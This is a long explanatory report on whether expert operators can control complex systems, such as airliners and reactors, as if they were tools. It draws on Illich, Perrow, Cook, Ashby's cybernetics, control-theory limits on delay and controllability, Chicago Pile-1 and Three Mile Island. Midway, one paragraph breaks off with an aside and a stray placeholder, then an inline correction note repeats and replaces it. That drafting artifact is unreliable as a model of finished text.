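# Can expert operators control complex systems as if they were tools?

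## Tools, systems and the claim about expert control

People learn to control both hammers and airliners. A hammer is a simple object with a familiar effect, but an airline crew works with thousands of parts, several computers and many people on the ground, and the whole system can behave in ways that nobody involved foresaw. Societies still entrust airliners, power stations and operating theatres to experts, assuming that people who know how such systems fail can keep them under control. Safety engineers, psychologists and sociologists have examined that assumption and disagree about how far it holds.

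A carpenter can predict the effect of a hammer blow because it depends almost entirely on the weight of the head and the speed of the swing. The same swing will have nearly the same effect tomorrow. The carpenter can see the nail, and a loose hammer head usually rattles before it flies off. If the nail starts to bend, the carpenter can pull it out, having wasted only one nail.

In ordinary flight, a trained crew comes fairly close to controlling an airliner as if it were a tool. Pilots know how the nose will respond to a given pull on the controls, and they can look up how much runway they need at a given weight and temperature. The differences from a tool appear when something goes wrong. On many modern airliners, a computer translates the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. After certain failures it drops some of its protections, so the same pull can have a different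 effect. The crew also relies on sensors for most of what it knows about the aircraft's condition, and a blocked airspeed probe can produce a plausible but wrong reading. A crew may have minutes to correct an error at cruising height but only a few seconds to correct the same error on final approach.

Based on this comparison, a person has tool-like control of something when they can predict its behaviour, reproduce that behaviour, observe its state, and correct it in time to prevent serious harm. A tool is a device that meets all four conditions for its user. This report uses the conditions as its own working test to compare evidence from people with very different vocabularies. They are not an established standard in any field.

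### The user's position and the system's behaviour

Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Roman Catholic priest who became a historian and critic of modern institutions, distinguished tools from systems by where the user stands in relation to them. In interviews broadcast in *The Corruption of Christianity*, a series on the Canadian radio programme Ideas, he traced the general idea of a tool to the twelfth century. Plato and Pliny, he said, used the word *organon* for both the hand and the hammering hand. Medieval writers began to describe the hammer as a thing made for hammering, whoever picked it up, and the sword as a thing made for killing, whether a noble or a peasant held it. Illich called this distance between the operator and the instrument "distality", and it allows a user to bring any purpose to a tool.

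Ivan Illich argues that the distance between user and tool disappears in a system. His example is a man with a dog on a leash. Once people think of man and dog as a single system, the man is part of what he regulates. In *Philosophy... Artifacts... Friendship*, a 1996 lecture, Illich told an audience of Catholic philosophers that an object which becomes a system loses the "otherness" that makes it a tool. Another wording of the lecture, which The New Atlantis reproduces as *Ivan Illich, "Philosophy… Artifacts… Friendship" (1996)*, says that systems "co-opt and integrate their user's hands, ears, and eyes". David Cayley, who recorded the radio interviews with Illich, puts it most plainly when he says that one uses a hammer but joins a network, in a text that the P2P Foundation reproduces as *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*.

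Illich was writing about faith, friendship and perception, not control rooms, but his idea has a practical side for operators. A crew that acts on its displays is part of a loop, so an error in the displays becomes an error in the crew's next action, which then changes what the displays show. Crew members can step outside the loop to check it only by finding another source of information.

Robert (2023), in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich’s later thinking*, counts this argument among the most hypothetical and debatable of Illich's later reflections. He reports that the philosopher Martin Fortier, a firm opponent of distality, thought it could be refuted for lack of empirical evidence. That seems a serious problem for Illich's historical thesis that an age of tools ended sometime between 1970 and 1980, but much less of a problem for the narrower point that an operator can be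 a working part of the system they control.

Engineers accept that narrower point but classify systems by how they behave. *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, a study by Judge, Elahi and colleagues for the Engineering X Safer Complex Systems programme, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system has clear boundaries and stable relations of cause and effect. Engineers can break it into parts, analyse each part, and combine the results into a reliable picture of the whole. Established methods suit it, including fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from each failure to its consequences.

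In the same study, a complex system's behaviour comes mainly from interactions. Its parts, including people and organisations, adapt to one another. Feedback loops make cause and effect hard to separate, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings is porous. Even from the same starting conditions, the system would probably not develop the same way twice. Judge and colleagues therefore advise managers of such systems to aim for "coping" and resilience instead of control.

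Judge and colleagues define a complex system partly as "largely unpredictable", and anyone who adopts that definition has answered the question about expert control before looking at any evidence. A more neutral definition is a set of interacting parts, often including people and software, whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part alone. This leaves open whether someone who has studied the whole can predict it, and Judge and colleagues allow that observers of the whole can often anticipate broad directions of change. They also treat proportionate response as a mark of systems that are merely complicated, not complex, which is too strict. The lift on a wing rises as the wing tilts up, then falls off past the stalling angle. That response is far from proportionate, yet test pilots chart it and ordinary pilots learn it.

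Illich's distinction and the engineers' often agree, but they can differ on a large, well-understood machine. Suppose that engineers understand a newspaper press completely and can predict every fault. They would call it complicated and say that its crew can control it. The later Illich might still say that the crew are inside a system, since they time their movements to the press and cannot use it for their own purposes. A hospital can produce the opposite disagreement. In his books of the 1970s Illich still counted large institutions as tools, and Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* says that he judged a tool in that period by whether it lets people reach their own ends or reshapes their ends to fit the means. A hospital could pass that test while its wards, pharmacies and laboratories interacted in ways that any engineer would call complex.

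Cars show why the choice of boundary matters. Robert contrasts the bicycle, Illich's model of a tool that extends its user's powers, with the motorcar, which began with much the same mechanical parts. He puts the average speed of motor vehicles over the day at about 9 miles an hour in large cities with an underground railway. A driver in such a city meets all four conditions for the car but fails at least two for the journey, because the journey depends on how everyone else drives.

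The working test uses behaviour as its criterion, as the engineers do. It also includes Illich's question of what system the operator is inside.

### Failures, operators and time

A failure mode is one way that a part or a whole system can fail. A valve sticking open and the same valve sticking shut are two failure modes, and they may require opposite responses. An expert operator is a person or crew with long training on a system and detailed knowledge of its failure modes.

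Operators act on a process model, their picture of how the system works and what state it is in. Experts have better process models than novices, but their models can still be wrong at a given moment, as when a crew believes a valve has closed because the switch is in the "closed" position. The risk of such errors grows under supervisory control, in which automation acts and a person watches and steps in when needed. Someone who is only watching gets less practice and less feel for the process than someone who steers by hand. Writers on artificial intelligence make a related distinction between tool AI, which returns an answer for a person to use, and agent AI, which takes actions itself.

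The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. He used the terms interactive complexity and tight coupling to describe such systems. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot readily see or understand. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that one failure quickly causes the next. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that, once started, must finish within a certain period. By that standard, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

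Both terms bear on the fourth condition, correction in time. An operator succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the left side adds up the time it takes to notice a deviation, to understand it and to act on it, and the right side is the time until serious harm. Interactive complexity lengthens noticing and understanding. Tight coupling shortens the time to harm. Training mostly works on the left side, and an expert who halves the time to understand a fault has gained a lot if the process allows ten minutes and nothing if it allows five seconds.

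### The claim in its strongest form

A defensible claim is that an expert can control a complex system as a tool within a limited region of its states. No sensible person extends this claim to every state an airliner or a reactor could reach. Any system has a region in which it behaves regularly, and an expert who knows the failure modes knows roughly where that region ends. If the expert keeps the system inside it and turns back at the first signs of trouble, the irregular behaviour outside never matters. Within the region the four conditions hold, so for practical purposes the system is a tool.

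The physician Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* provides much of the support for this. Cook argues that safe operation requires close acquaintance with failure, and that performance is more robust where operators can make out the "edge of the envelope", the point where performance starts to deteriorate, becomes hard to predict or becomes hard to recover. This description is nearly the opposite of the working test. He adds that operators need to know how their own actions move the system towards or away from the edge. He says they do this work all the time, mostly by choosing a familiar routine and sometimes by inventing a new one.

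Cook does not conclude that experts can control complex systems as if they were tools, and his short treatise also contains most of the material for the opposing case. He calls every action a practitioner takes a gamble, including those that succeed. Complex systems have many layers of defence, so a single failure rarely causes a catastrophe. Several small failures, each harmless alone, have to combine. The mix of hidden failures keeps changing as technology and working arrangements change, so an expert who learned last year's failures may face a different set this year.

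Perrow replies in *Normal Accidents* that designers add backups, buffers and alarms, but occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that the design, procedures and training did not anticipate. On this view, the dangerous failures are combinations that nobody has listed, so knowing each failure mode individually is not enough to anticipate them.

An expert who knows 200 failure modes faces 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible triples, not counting the order in which they occur or the failure modes missing from the list. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless or very improbable, but somebody has to know which ones are not, and no crew can rehearse a million cases.

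A defender of the claim can answer that the crew never needed the list. A driver who feels the car begin to skid eases off and steers into the skid without first finding out whether the road has ice or oil on it. In the same way an operator can learn to recognise that a system is leaving its normal region, whatever the cause, and apply a correction that works for many causes. I think this is the best move available to the defender, [PLACEHOLDER]

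*Correction: the paragraph above broke off with a first-person aside and a stray placeholder. The next paragraph replaces it, and the section continues from there.*

A defender of the claim can answer that the crew never needed the list. A driver who feels the car begin to skid eases off and steers into the skid without first finding out whether the road has ice or oil on it. Similarly, an operator can learn to recognise that a system is leaving its normal region, whatever the cause, and apply a correction that works for many causes. This answer holds when the operator can see the departure, but not when one failure hides another. An encyclopedia entry on Perrow's book, also titled *Normal Accidents*, describes a simple case in which two components fail, starting a fire and silencing the fire alarm. An expert who knows both failure modes perfectly may still learn of the fire too late. According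 to the same entry, an unexpected combination does not lead to an accident of Perrow's kind if people have enough time to solve the problem first. The dispute therefore depends on how often combined failures are hidden from the operator and how quickly they do harm.

### Degrees of control, and whose control it is

Each of the four conditions is a matter of degree. Predictions can fail one time in ten or one time in a million, and instruments can measure most of a system's state or very little of it. Judge and colleagues say that the split between complicated and complex is not absolute and that a system can change from one type to the other as its circumstances change. For example, authorities in California and on the US Gulf coast regularly evacuate and shelter thousands of people from wildfires and hurricanes, but the same task is a different problem during a pandemic, when crowded buses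 and shelters are themselves dangerous.

A system can also change slowly, and expertise in the old system may not carry over to the new one. In August 2019 a lightning strike set off a power cut that affected over a million users in England and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. Over the previous decade Britain had come to rely more on many small generators connected to the local distribution network. Judge and colleagues report that the generation lost from these may have exceeded that lost from the two major power stations that shut down. They also report that reviews found possible mismatches between the new grid and practices, software and design codes from the days of centralised generation.

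The operator also does not decide alone how close a system runs to the limit of safe operation. Cook (2015), in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, pictures work as a point moving within economic, workload and "acceptable performance" boundaries. Management pressure for efficiency and the burden of work push the point towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Most movements are small and many are predictable, and an organisation can make the point look stable over time by shifting resources to offset them. An expert who knows exactly where the safe region ends may still work for an employer whose schedule keeps the system close to that limit.

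Control by an operator, by an organisation and by designers are different, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. An operator controls a system minute by minute. An organisation sets staffing, maintenance and pace, and it can keep the accident rate low even if no employee can predict the next fault. It can also hold knowledge that never reaches the person on shift. Judge and colleagues call such gaps "unknown knowns" and found them in many of their cases. Designers act before the operator arrives, for example by building a press that will not start with its guard open. The guard protects experts and beginners equally, so the press's safety record is little evidence of either one's skill. Designers can also give operators more time to act by adding slack and better sensors, although Cook warns that the remedies people add after an accident usually increase a system's coupling and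 complexity.

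## What control theory requires of any operator

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by acting on its inputs. Engineers use it to design autopilots and thermostats, but its results also apply to a person at a control panel. Its equations describe what the controller can sense, what it can do and how long it takes to respond. Experience is not a separate variable, so a limit derived from these equations applies to experts and beginners alike. Training helps only if it changes one of those quantities, for example by shortening a crew's response time, or helps the operator choose better among the available actions.

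### Reaching a state and seeing it

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what it will do next. For a tank of liquid, the state might be the level and the temperature. In the simplest useful model, the state $x$ has $N$ entries and changes according to

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

where $u$ stands for the operator's inputs and $y$ for the instrument readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the parts of the system act on one another, $B$ describes where the inputs enter, and $C$ describes what the sensors measure.

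A system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if the operator can work out its state from the readings and a record of the inputs. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave his name to the standard test. A system is controllable exactly when the matrix

$$[\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \ldots,\; A^{N-1}B\,]$$

has rank $N$. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the operator can push the state. $B$ holds the direct pushes, and the later blocks hold the pushes that reach other parts through the system's own connections. If the rank is below $N$, some combination of the state variables is out of reach. The test for observability is the same, with $C$, $CA$ and so on stacked in place of the blocks above.

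Suppose that two identical chemical vessels share one cooling valve. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the number of degrees by which each vessel is above its target:

$$\dot{x}_1 = a x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = a x_2 + u$$

The test matrix has two identical rows, so its rank is one instead of the required two. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the input, so the operator cannot control the gap between the vessels. The gap follows $\dot{g} = a g$, which gives $g(t) = g(0)e^{at}$. If $a$ is negative, the gap closes by itself and the lack of control does no harm. If the reaction heats itself and $a$ is 0.1 per minute, a gap of one degree grows to ten degrees in 23 minutes, whatever the operator does with the valve. The operator can cool both vessels until the hotter one is back on target, but the other will then be ten degrees too cold.

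Now suppose the only gauge shows the average of the two temperatures. The operator then cannot see the gap either, and the gauge can read exactly on target while one vessel overheats. Practice on the plant would not reveal the problem. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, point out that uncontrollable or unobservable states do not affect the relation between inputs and outputs. An operator who moves the valve will therefore see the gauge respond as expected, however large the gap is.

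Two real vessels are never quite identical. If the rates are 0.100 and 0.101 per minute, the system passes Kálmán's test, but the operator is hardly better off. The gap now follows $\dot{g} = 0.100\,g - 0.001\,x_2$, so to stop a gap of one degree from growing, the operator has to hold the second vessel 100 degrees above its target. Cowan and colleagues call such a system "almost uncontrollable". They argue that being close to uncontrollable matters more in practice than whether a system passes the formal test, because nearly every system does. Similarly, if a system is almost unobservable, a controller that relies on estimates of its hidden state will have a very small margin of stability. The usual remedy is for a designer to add another input or sensor, which an operator on shift cannot do.

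Even when a system is controllable, an operator may be able to bring it to a desired state but not keep it there. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values requires at least as many independent inputs as quantities.

The test also assumes that the input can be any size, but real valves open only so far. Suppose a temperature deviation grows by 10 percent a minute and full cooling removes 5 degrees a minute. If the deviation is below 50 degrees, the operator can bring the temperature back. Above 50 degrees, no operator can, because the process adds heat faster than the cooling removes it. That boundary is a precise case of Cook's "edge of the envelope". An expert who knows where it is has an advantage over a beginner because the expert can stay well away from it, but that advantage is gone once the temperature has crossed it.

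### Enough responses for the disturbances

An operator may see a fault clearly and still have no suitable response to it. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated this limit in general form as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

Suppose a plant is subject to 60 different disturbances and its operator has 12 different responses. Ashby assumes that if the operator keeps to one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. At least one response has to be used for five or more disturbances, so at least $60/12 = 5$ outcomes remain possible however well the operator chooses. Holding the plant to a single outcome would take 60 responses.

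Knowing the failure modes helps the operator use the twelve responses well, though it does not add a thirteenth. An operator who matches responses to disturbances badly could end up with far more than five outcomes. The five outcomes might all be acceptable, for instance if they are slightly different temperatures within the safe range.

The lower bound in Ashby's law holds only if no single response brings two disturbances to the same outcome, and many safety systems are designed so that one response does. Steering into a skid, for example, has much the same result on ice as on oil. If each response could do this for five disturbances, the lower bound would fall from five outcomes to one, and 12 responses might be enough for all 60 disturbances. This is the mathematical form of the argument that an operator can apply a general correction without identifying the cause. Whether the argument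 holds for a given plant depends on how many faults can be corrected by the same response, which Ashby's law does not determine.

### Whether good control requires a model

Choosing a response well seems to require some picture of the system. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove it. They considered a system with events $S$, a regulator with actions $R$, and outcomes $Z$ that depend on both. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

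$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

is as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

Conant and Ashby's proof considers a regulator that, when the system is in a certain state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions used in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and the designer can keep one of them and discard the rest without any loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, a mapping $h: S \to R$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

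That is much less than the title implies. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those "unnecessarily complex". Their definition of a model also requires very little. A binder that lists the right action for every state would qualify, even if the crew using it did not know why the actions worked. So would a regulator that always took the same action, if that action always produced the same outcome. Outcome entropy also doesn't measure whether outcomes are good, so it would be zero for a plant that burned down every time.

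Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing, in earlier blog posts, that the original theorem does not prove its title. They also point to research on artificial life, which has produced many simulated creatures and simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. Their replacement theorem defines success differently. An observer marks out a "good set" of joint states of the controller and its surroundings, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The controller is a good regulator if the good set contains a region that the combined system never leaves once inside. This region can be smaller than the good set, because a room at 24.9 °C with the heater fully on is in the good set but about to leave it.

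They prove that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them based on what it senses. The theorem covers even the simple robots because the beliefs can be trivial. The beliefs also depend partly on how the observer describes the controller. The theorem is not evidence about what a human operator must know.

Their definition of regulation is more useful here because it gives an exact meaning to the claim that an expert can control a system within a limited region. The system and operator together must never leave that region. But the theorem covers only deterministic systems, so a disturbance from outside the model can still push the system out of the region.

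Control engineers have a related, more definite result, the internal model principle of Francis and Wonham from the mid-1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can perfectly regulate against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. A car's cruise control, for example, can hold its speed exactly on a steady slope only if it adds up past errors in speed, because the accumulated sum keeps the throttle open after the error has gone. This running total is the controller's copy of the disturbance, so the copy can be very simple.

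Before they reach their theorem, Conant and Ashby distinguish between regulators that respond to errors and regulators that respond to the causes of errors, and this distinction is a better argument for expert knowledge than the theorem. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood cools. The skin senses cold air earlier, so the body can act before that happens. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. Likewise, a crew that knows how a failed pump will affect the pressure can act when the pump fails, while a crew that watches only the pressure gauge has to wait for the pressure to fall.

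### Delay

The value of that head start depends on how fast the trouble grows. Let $x$ be a deviation that grows at rate $r$ if nobody intervenes, and suppose the operator corrects it in proportion to its size, with strength $k$, after a delay $d$:

$$\dot{x}(t) = r\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so $k$ must exceed $r$. But it must not be too strong, because it answers an error that is already out of date, and an excessive correction sends the system past its target and into growing swings. At the boundary between swings that shrink and swings that grow, the deviation oscillates steadily at some frequency $\omega$. Putting such an oscillation into the equation gives $r = k\cos(\omega d)$ and $\omega = k\sin(\omega d)$, and therefore

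$$\frac{\tan(\omega d)}{\omega d} = \frac{1}{rd}$$

For angles between zero and a right angle, the left side is greater than 1, so a workable range of corrections exists only if $rd < 1$.

The range of corrections that stabilise the process narrows quickly as $rd$ approaches 1, where no correction works. When $rd$ is 0.1, any correction between 1 and about 15 times the growth rate will stabilise the process. The upper end falls to about 2.5 times when $rd$ is 0.5, and to about 1.17 times when it is 0.9, where the operator has to judge the strength of the correction to within a few percent.

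Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, designed a test based on this kind of limit. A person tried to stabilise a simple process while the apparatus made it steadily more unstable, until the person lost control. The instability at that point depended mainly on the operator's effective time delay, as expected from the inequality. For example, an effective delay of 0.2 seconds gives a theoretical ceiling of 5 per second on the growth rate, at which a deviation doubles every 0.14 seconds. A person should lose control somewhat below this ceiling, because near it the range of corrections that work is too narrow to hit reliably.

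The equipment adds delays of its own. Queijo and Riley, in *Fixed-Base Simulator Study of the Effect of Time Delays in Visual Cues*, had a pilot at NASA's Langley Research Center follow a target aircraft while the display lagged by 0.047 to 0.297 seconds. They tried 17 aircraft configurations, and the pilot could tolerate longer delays in those that handled better. Designers can therefore make longer delays tolerable by improving the aircraft's handling.

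The same inequality applies to organisations, whose delays are far longer. Since a process growing at rate $r$ doubles in $0.69/r$, proportional correction works only if the doubling time is longer than about 0.7 of the delay. A control room that takes ten minutes to diagnose a fault and act on it can handle a fault that takes more than about seven minutes to double. For a company that needs five days to approve a change, the limit is about three and a half days. If an infection doubles every two days in a hospital whose managers need a week to respond, it will have grown elevenfold before their first measure takes effect, and a measure in proportion to last week's cases will be far too small.

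A process that does not grow by itself sets no such limit, since the operator can leave it alone. But a hasty operator can still make it unstable. When $r = 0$, corrections produce growing swings once $kd$ exceeds about 1.57. Psychologists have studied this kind of instability in experiments on delayed feedback.

An operator who has an exact model of the process and a record of recent actions can do better than correct in proportion to the last known error. The operator can calculate where the process will be when the next correction takes effect, and correct for that. In theory this works for any delay, which is a far stronger reason to have a good process model than the good regulator theorem provides. But even with an exact model, an operator can't predict a disturbance that arrives without warning, and that disturbance grows by a factor of $e^{rd}$ before any operator's response can take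 effect. The factor is 2.7 when $rd$ is 1, about 20 when it is 3, and about 22,000 when it is 10. Errors in the prediction grow in the same way.

### Chicago Pile-1

The first nuclear reactor shows what an expert can do when growth is slow enough. Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 from graphite and uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, and ran it on 2 December 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The multiplication factor $m$ is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies away if $m$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $m$ is above 1. Engineers express the distance from 1 as the reactivity, $\rho = (m-1)/m$.

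Almost all the neutrons appear at the moment of fission. A fraction $\beta$ of about 0.0065 appears later, when certain fission products decay, at a rate $\lambda$ of about 0.08 per second, or after 12.5 seconds on average. If $\Lambda$ is the time between one generation of prompt neutrons and the next, the simplest standard model gives the growth rate $s$ of the reaction as the positive solution of

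$$\rho = \Lambda s + \frac{\beta s}{s + \lambda}$$

With $\rho = 0.001$ and $\Lambda = 0.001$ seconds, $s$ is about 0.014 per second, so the reaction takes about 70 seconds to grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If every neutron were prompt, $s$ would be $\rho/\Lambda$, and the same growth would take one second. For a crew that needs five seconds to drop a control rod, $rd$ is about 0.07 with the delayed neutrons and 5 without them. In those five seconds, the reaction would grow by about 7 percent with the delayed neutrons and nearly 150-fold without them. People can manage the reaction by hand only because of the delayed neutrons, which make up less than 1 percent of the total.

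*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence, credits the success of the experiment to understanding more than to visible safety measures. Fermi ordered a control rod, a wooden plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it, to be pulled out another twelve inches. He predicted that the radioactivity would "climb and continue to climb". With a multiplication factor of 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down.

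These figures agree only roughly with the physics. Fourteen doublings do give a factor of 16,384, but in the simple model above, a multiplication factor of 1.0006 gives a doubling time of just under a minute and a half. Two minutes is closer to the time for growth by a factor of $e$. Some of the discrepancy arises because the simple model lumps all the delayed neutrons together, but the historical numbers are still best read as approximate. With either doubling time, Fermi had minutes to act.

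Fermi also knew where the slow region ended. At a reactivity of about 0.65 percent, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the delayed ones no longer slow its growth. He stopped at about a tenth of that. The account oversimplifies when it describes what lies beyond this threshold as an explosion. With the constants above, the growth time at the threshold would be about a second and a half. That is too fast for a person with a rod to control, but what happens next depends on how the pile responds to heat.

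By the working test, Fermi had tool-like control. He could predict the effect of moving the rod, his instruments showed the intensity, smaller piles had given him practice, and he could reverse the change in time. This was easier for him than it would be for most operators because he had designed the system, a single quantity mattered far more than the rest, and the pile ran at so little power that heat hardly affected it. In a power reactor, heat, steam and accumulated fission products all alter reactivity, and the crew at Chernobyl in 1986 had to contend with all three at once.

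According to the same account, Fermi could also have been wrong about the physics. The designers of the thermonuclear weapon tested at Castle Bravo wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert, and the yield was three times what they had predicted. If some unknown effect in the Chicago pile had raised the multiplication factor to 1.02 as the intensity climbed, the growth time would have fallen below a tenth of a second. One success cannot show how often experts are right to be this confident.

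### How many failures there are to know

Fermi had one main quantity to follow. The crew of a plant with many parts faces the combinations of failures that Perrow warned about. If 100 parts can each fail in only one way, there are 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples.

Suppose that each part has one chance in a thousand of failing during a shift, independently of the others. Two or more parts will fail in about one shift in 200, and three or more in about one in 6,700, but any particular pair will fail together in only about one shift in a million. Over a long career, an operator will therefore meet several double failures and can learn from them how double failures tend to go, but almost every one will be a pair that the operator has never seen before.

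Modular design can remove most of the problem. If the 100 parts are divided into ten modules of ten, and a failure inside one module cannot affect the inside of another, the operator has only 450 pairs and 1,200 triples to know within modules. If the rest of the plant can be exposed to just one kind of failure from each module, the combinations between modules add 45 pairs and 120 triples. The totals are then 495 pairs instead of 4,950, and 1,320 triples instead of 161,700. In practice the operator may need to know only the combinations between modules and can leave those within modules to a repair shop.

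This works only if the boundaries between modules hold during failures as well as in normal operation. A shared power supply, a fire in a room that houses two modules, or the same software error in all ten would break them. A module would also break them if it could fail in many outwardly different ways, as with a sensor that may send a plausible wrong value instead of going silent. Perrow's interactive complexity consists largely of such hidden connections, which a plant can have even if it looks modular on its drawings.

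### Controlling a network from a few points

When connections are unavoidable, an operator might hope to control the whole system from a few well-chosen points. In *Nature* in 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási modeled a system as a network of nodes joined by directed links and asked how many "driver nodes" need an independent input to control all of it. Because nobody knows the exact strength of the links in most real networks, they used structural controllability, meaning that the system passes Kálmán's test for almost all possible strengths.

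They found that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links the nodes have. In many real networks, driver nodes are a large share of all the nodes, so a few inputs are not enough to control them. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that sparse networks with unevenly distributed links are the hardest to control, and that they are very common in real systems, including the networks cells use to regulate their genes.

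Cowan and colleagues replied that the result depends on an assumption about the nodes. In Liu and colleagues' model, a node keeps its value unless another node changes it or the network data include a link from the node to itself. Most real nodes drift back towards a resting level. Molecules break down, for example, and a neuron without input returns to its baseline. Once the model includes this drift, a single input is enough for structural controllability in any such network.

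The proof resembles the example of the two vessels. One input drives every node, no links connect the nodes, and each node has a different rate of return. This system passes Kálmán's test, and a theorem about structural controllability extends the result to almost all other values of the rates and links. But two vessels with rates of 0.100 and 0.101 also pass the test, and no sensible operator would want to run them from one valve. Cowan and colleagues themselves call their conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and offer it as a reason to doubt the method. They also concede that the original assumption may be reasonable when the controller works much faster than the nodes drift.

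*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) changes a different assumption, placing the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes. The same real networks then have quite different properties, and gene regulatory networks, which were among the hardest to control in the original analysis, become particularly easy. Working out how many points of control a system needs therefore requires knowing how each part behaves as well as which parts are connected.

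### From idealised models to real plants

All these theorems are about models, and how well they apply to a real plant depends on the kind of result. A proof that control is possible applies poorly because it usually assumes unlimited inputs, exact parameters or noiseless sensors. A plant that satisfies the theorem on paper may be unmanageable in practice, as the two nearly identical vessels are.

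Proofs that control is impossible transfer better from models to real systems, but they also need checking. Near a standstill, the linear model of a car fails Kálmán's test because neither the pedals nor the steering wheel can move the car sideways. Drivers still park in tight spaces by moving forwards and backwards with the wheels turned, which uses behaviour that the linear model leaves out. An expert can sometimes find a similar manoeuvre in a plant that the simplified equations describe as uncontrollable.

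Operators have less room to get around the limit set by delay through ingenuity, because it depends only on how fast a deviation grows and how soon the first correction takes effect, both of which engineers can measure on the plant itself. If an unforeseen fault doubles in size every ten seconds and the fastest crew needs thirty seconds to affect it, the fault will be eight times its original size before the crew's skill can make any difference.

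## Accident investigations and the theory of normal accidents

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what the plant was doing, what the crew could see and when the crew acted, often to the second. Their reports come close to a direct check of the working test on real equipment. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania also led to the best-known argument that there are systems no one can reliably control.

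### Three Mile Island

The station's second unit was a pressurised-water reactor. Pumps drove water past the hot fuel at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid, and steam generators passed the heat to a separate loop that drove the turbine. The pressuriser, a tank of water with a cushion of steam on top, was attached to the reactor loop. The crew used the level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor held. A relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too high. If it stuck open, the crew could close a block valve in the same pipe.

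Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed air that operated some nearby valves. The same kind of leak had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor loop was losing less heat, so its water expanded, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant had behaved as its designers intended. But radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat, so the core needed cooling.

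Emergency pumps started automatically to feed the steam generators, and at 14 seconds an operator saw that they were running. No water reached the generators, because a valve in each of the two supply lines was closed. Somebody had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators never established whether anyone had reopened them. Each valve had a light on the panel that showed it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. After eight minutes the operator Craig Faust checked the panel, found the valves closed and opened them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that this delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it distracted the crew.

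The crew took much longer to discover that the relief valve had stuck open. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had fallen. The crew saw its indicator light go out and concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only that the electrical power used to open the valve was off, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve closed.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started two high-pressure injection pumps, which together sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. But the level in the pressuriser was rising. The crew had learned in training to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because the pressure is hard to control without a steam cushion. The operator Edward Frederick therefore turned off one pump after about two and a half minutes and cut the other to less than 100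 gallons a minute. About a minute later, water in the reactor loop began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose further even as the reactor lost water, and the crew responded by draining still more.

In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of its total. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, and the injection pumps could have supplied three times that if the crew had left them running.

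A high level in the pressuriser could mean that the reactor had too much water or that its water was boiling away, and these needed opposite responses. Pressure and temperature together would have distinguished the two, since they determine whether water boils, but the crew had no display that combined them. In control theory's terms, the readings were enough to work out this part of the plant's state, but the crew did not do so, with over 100 alarms going off in the first few minutes.

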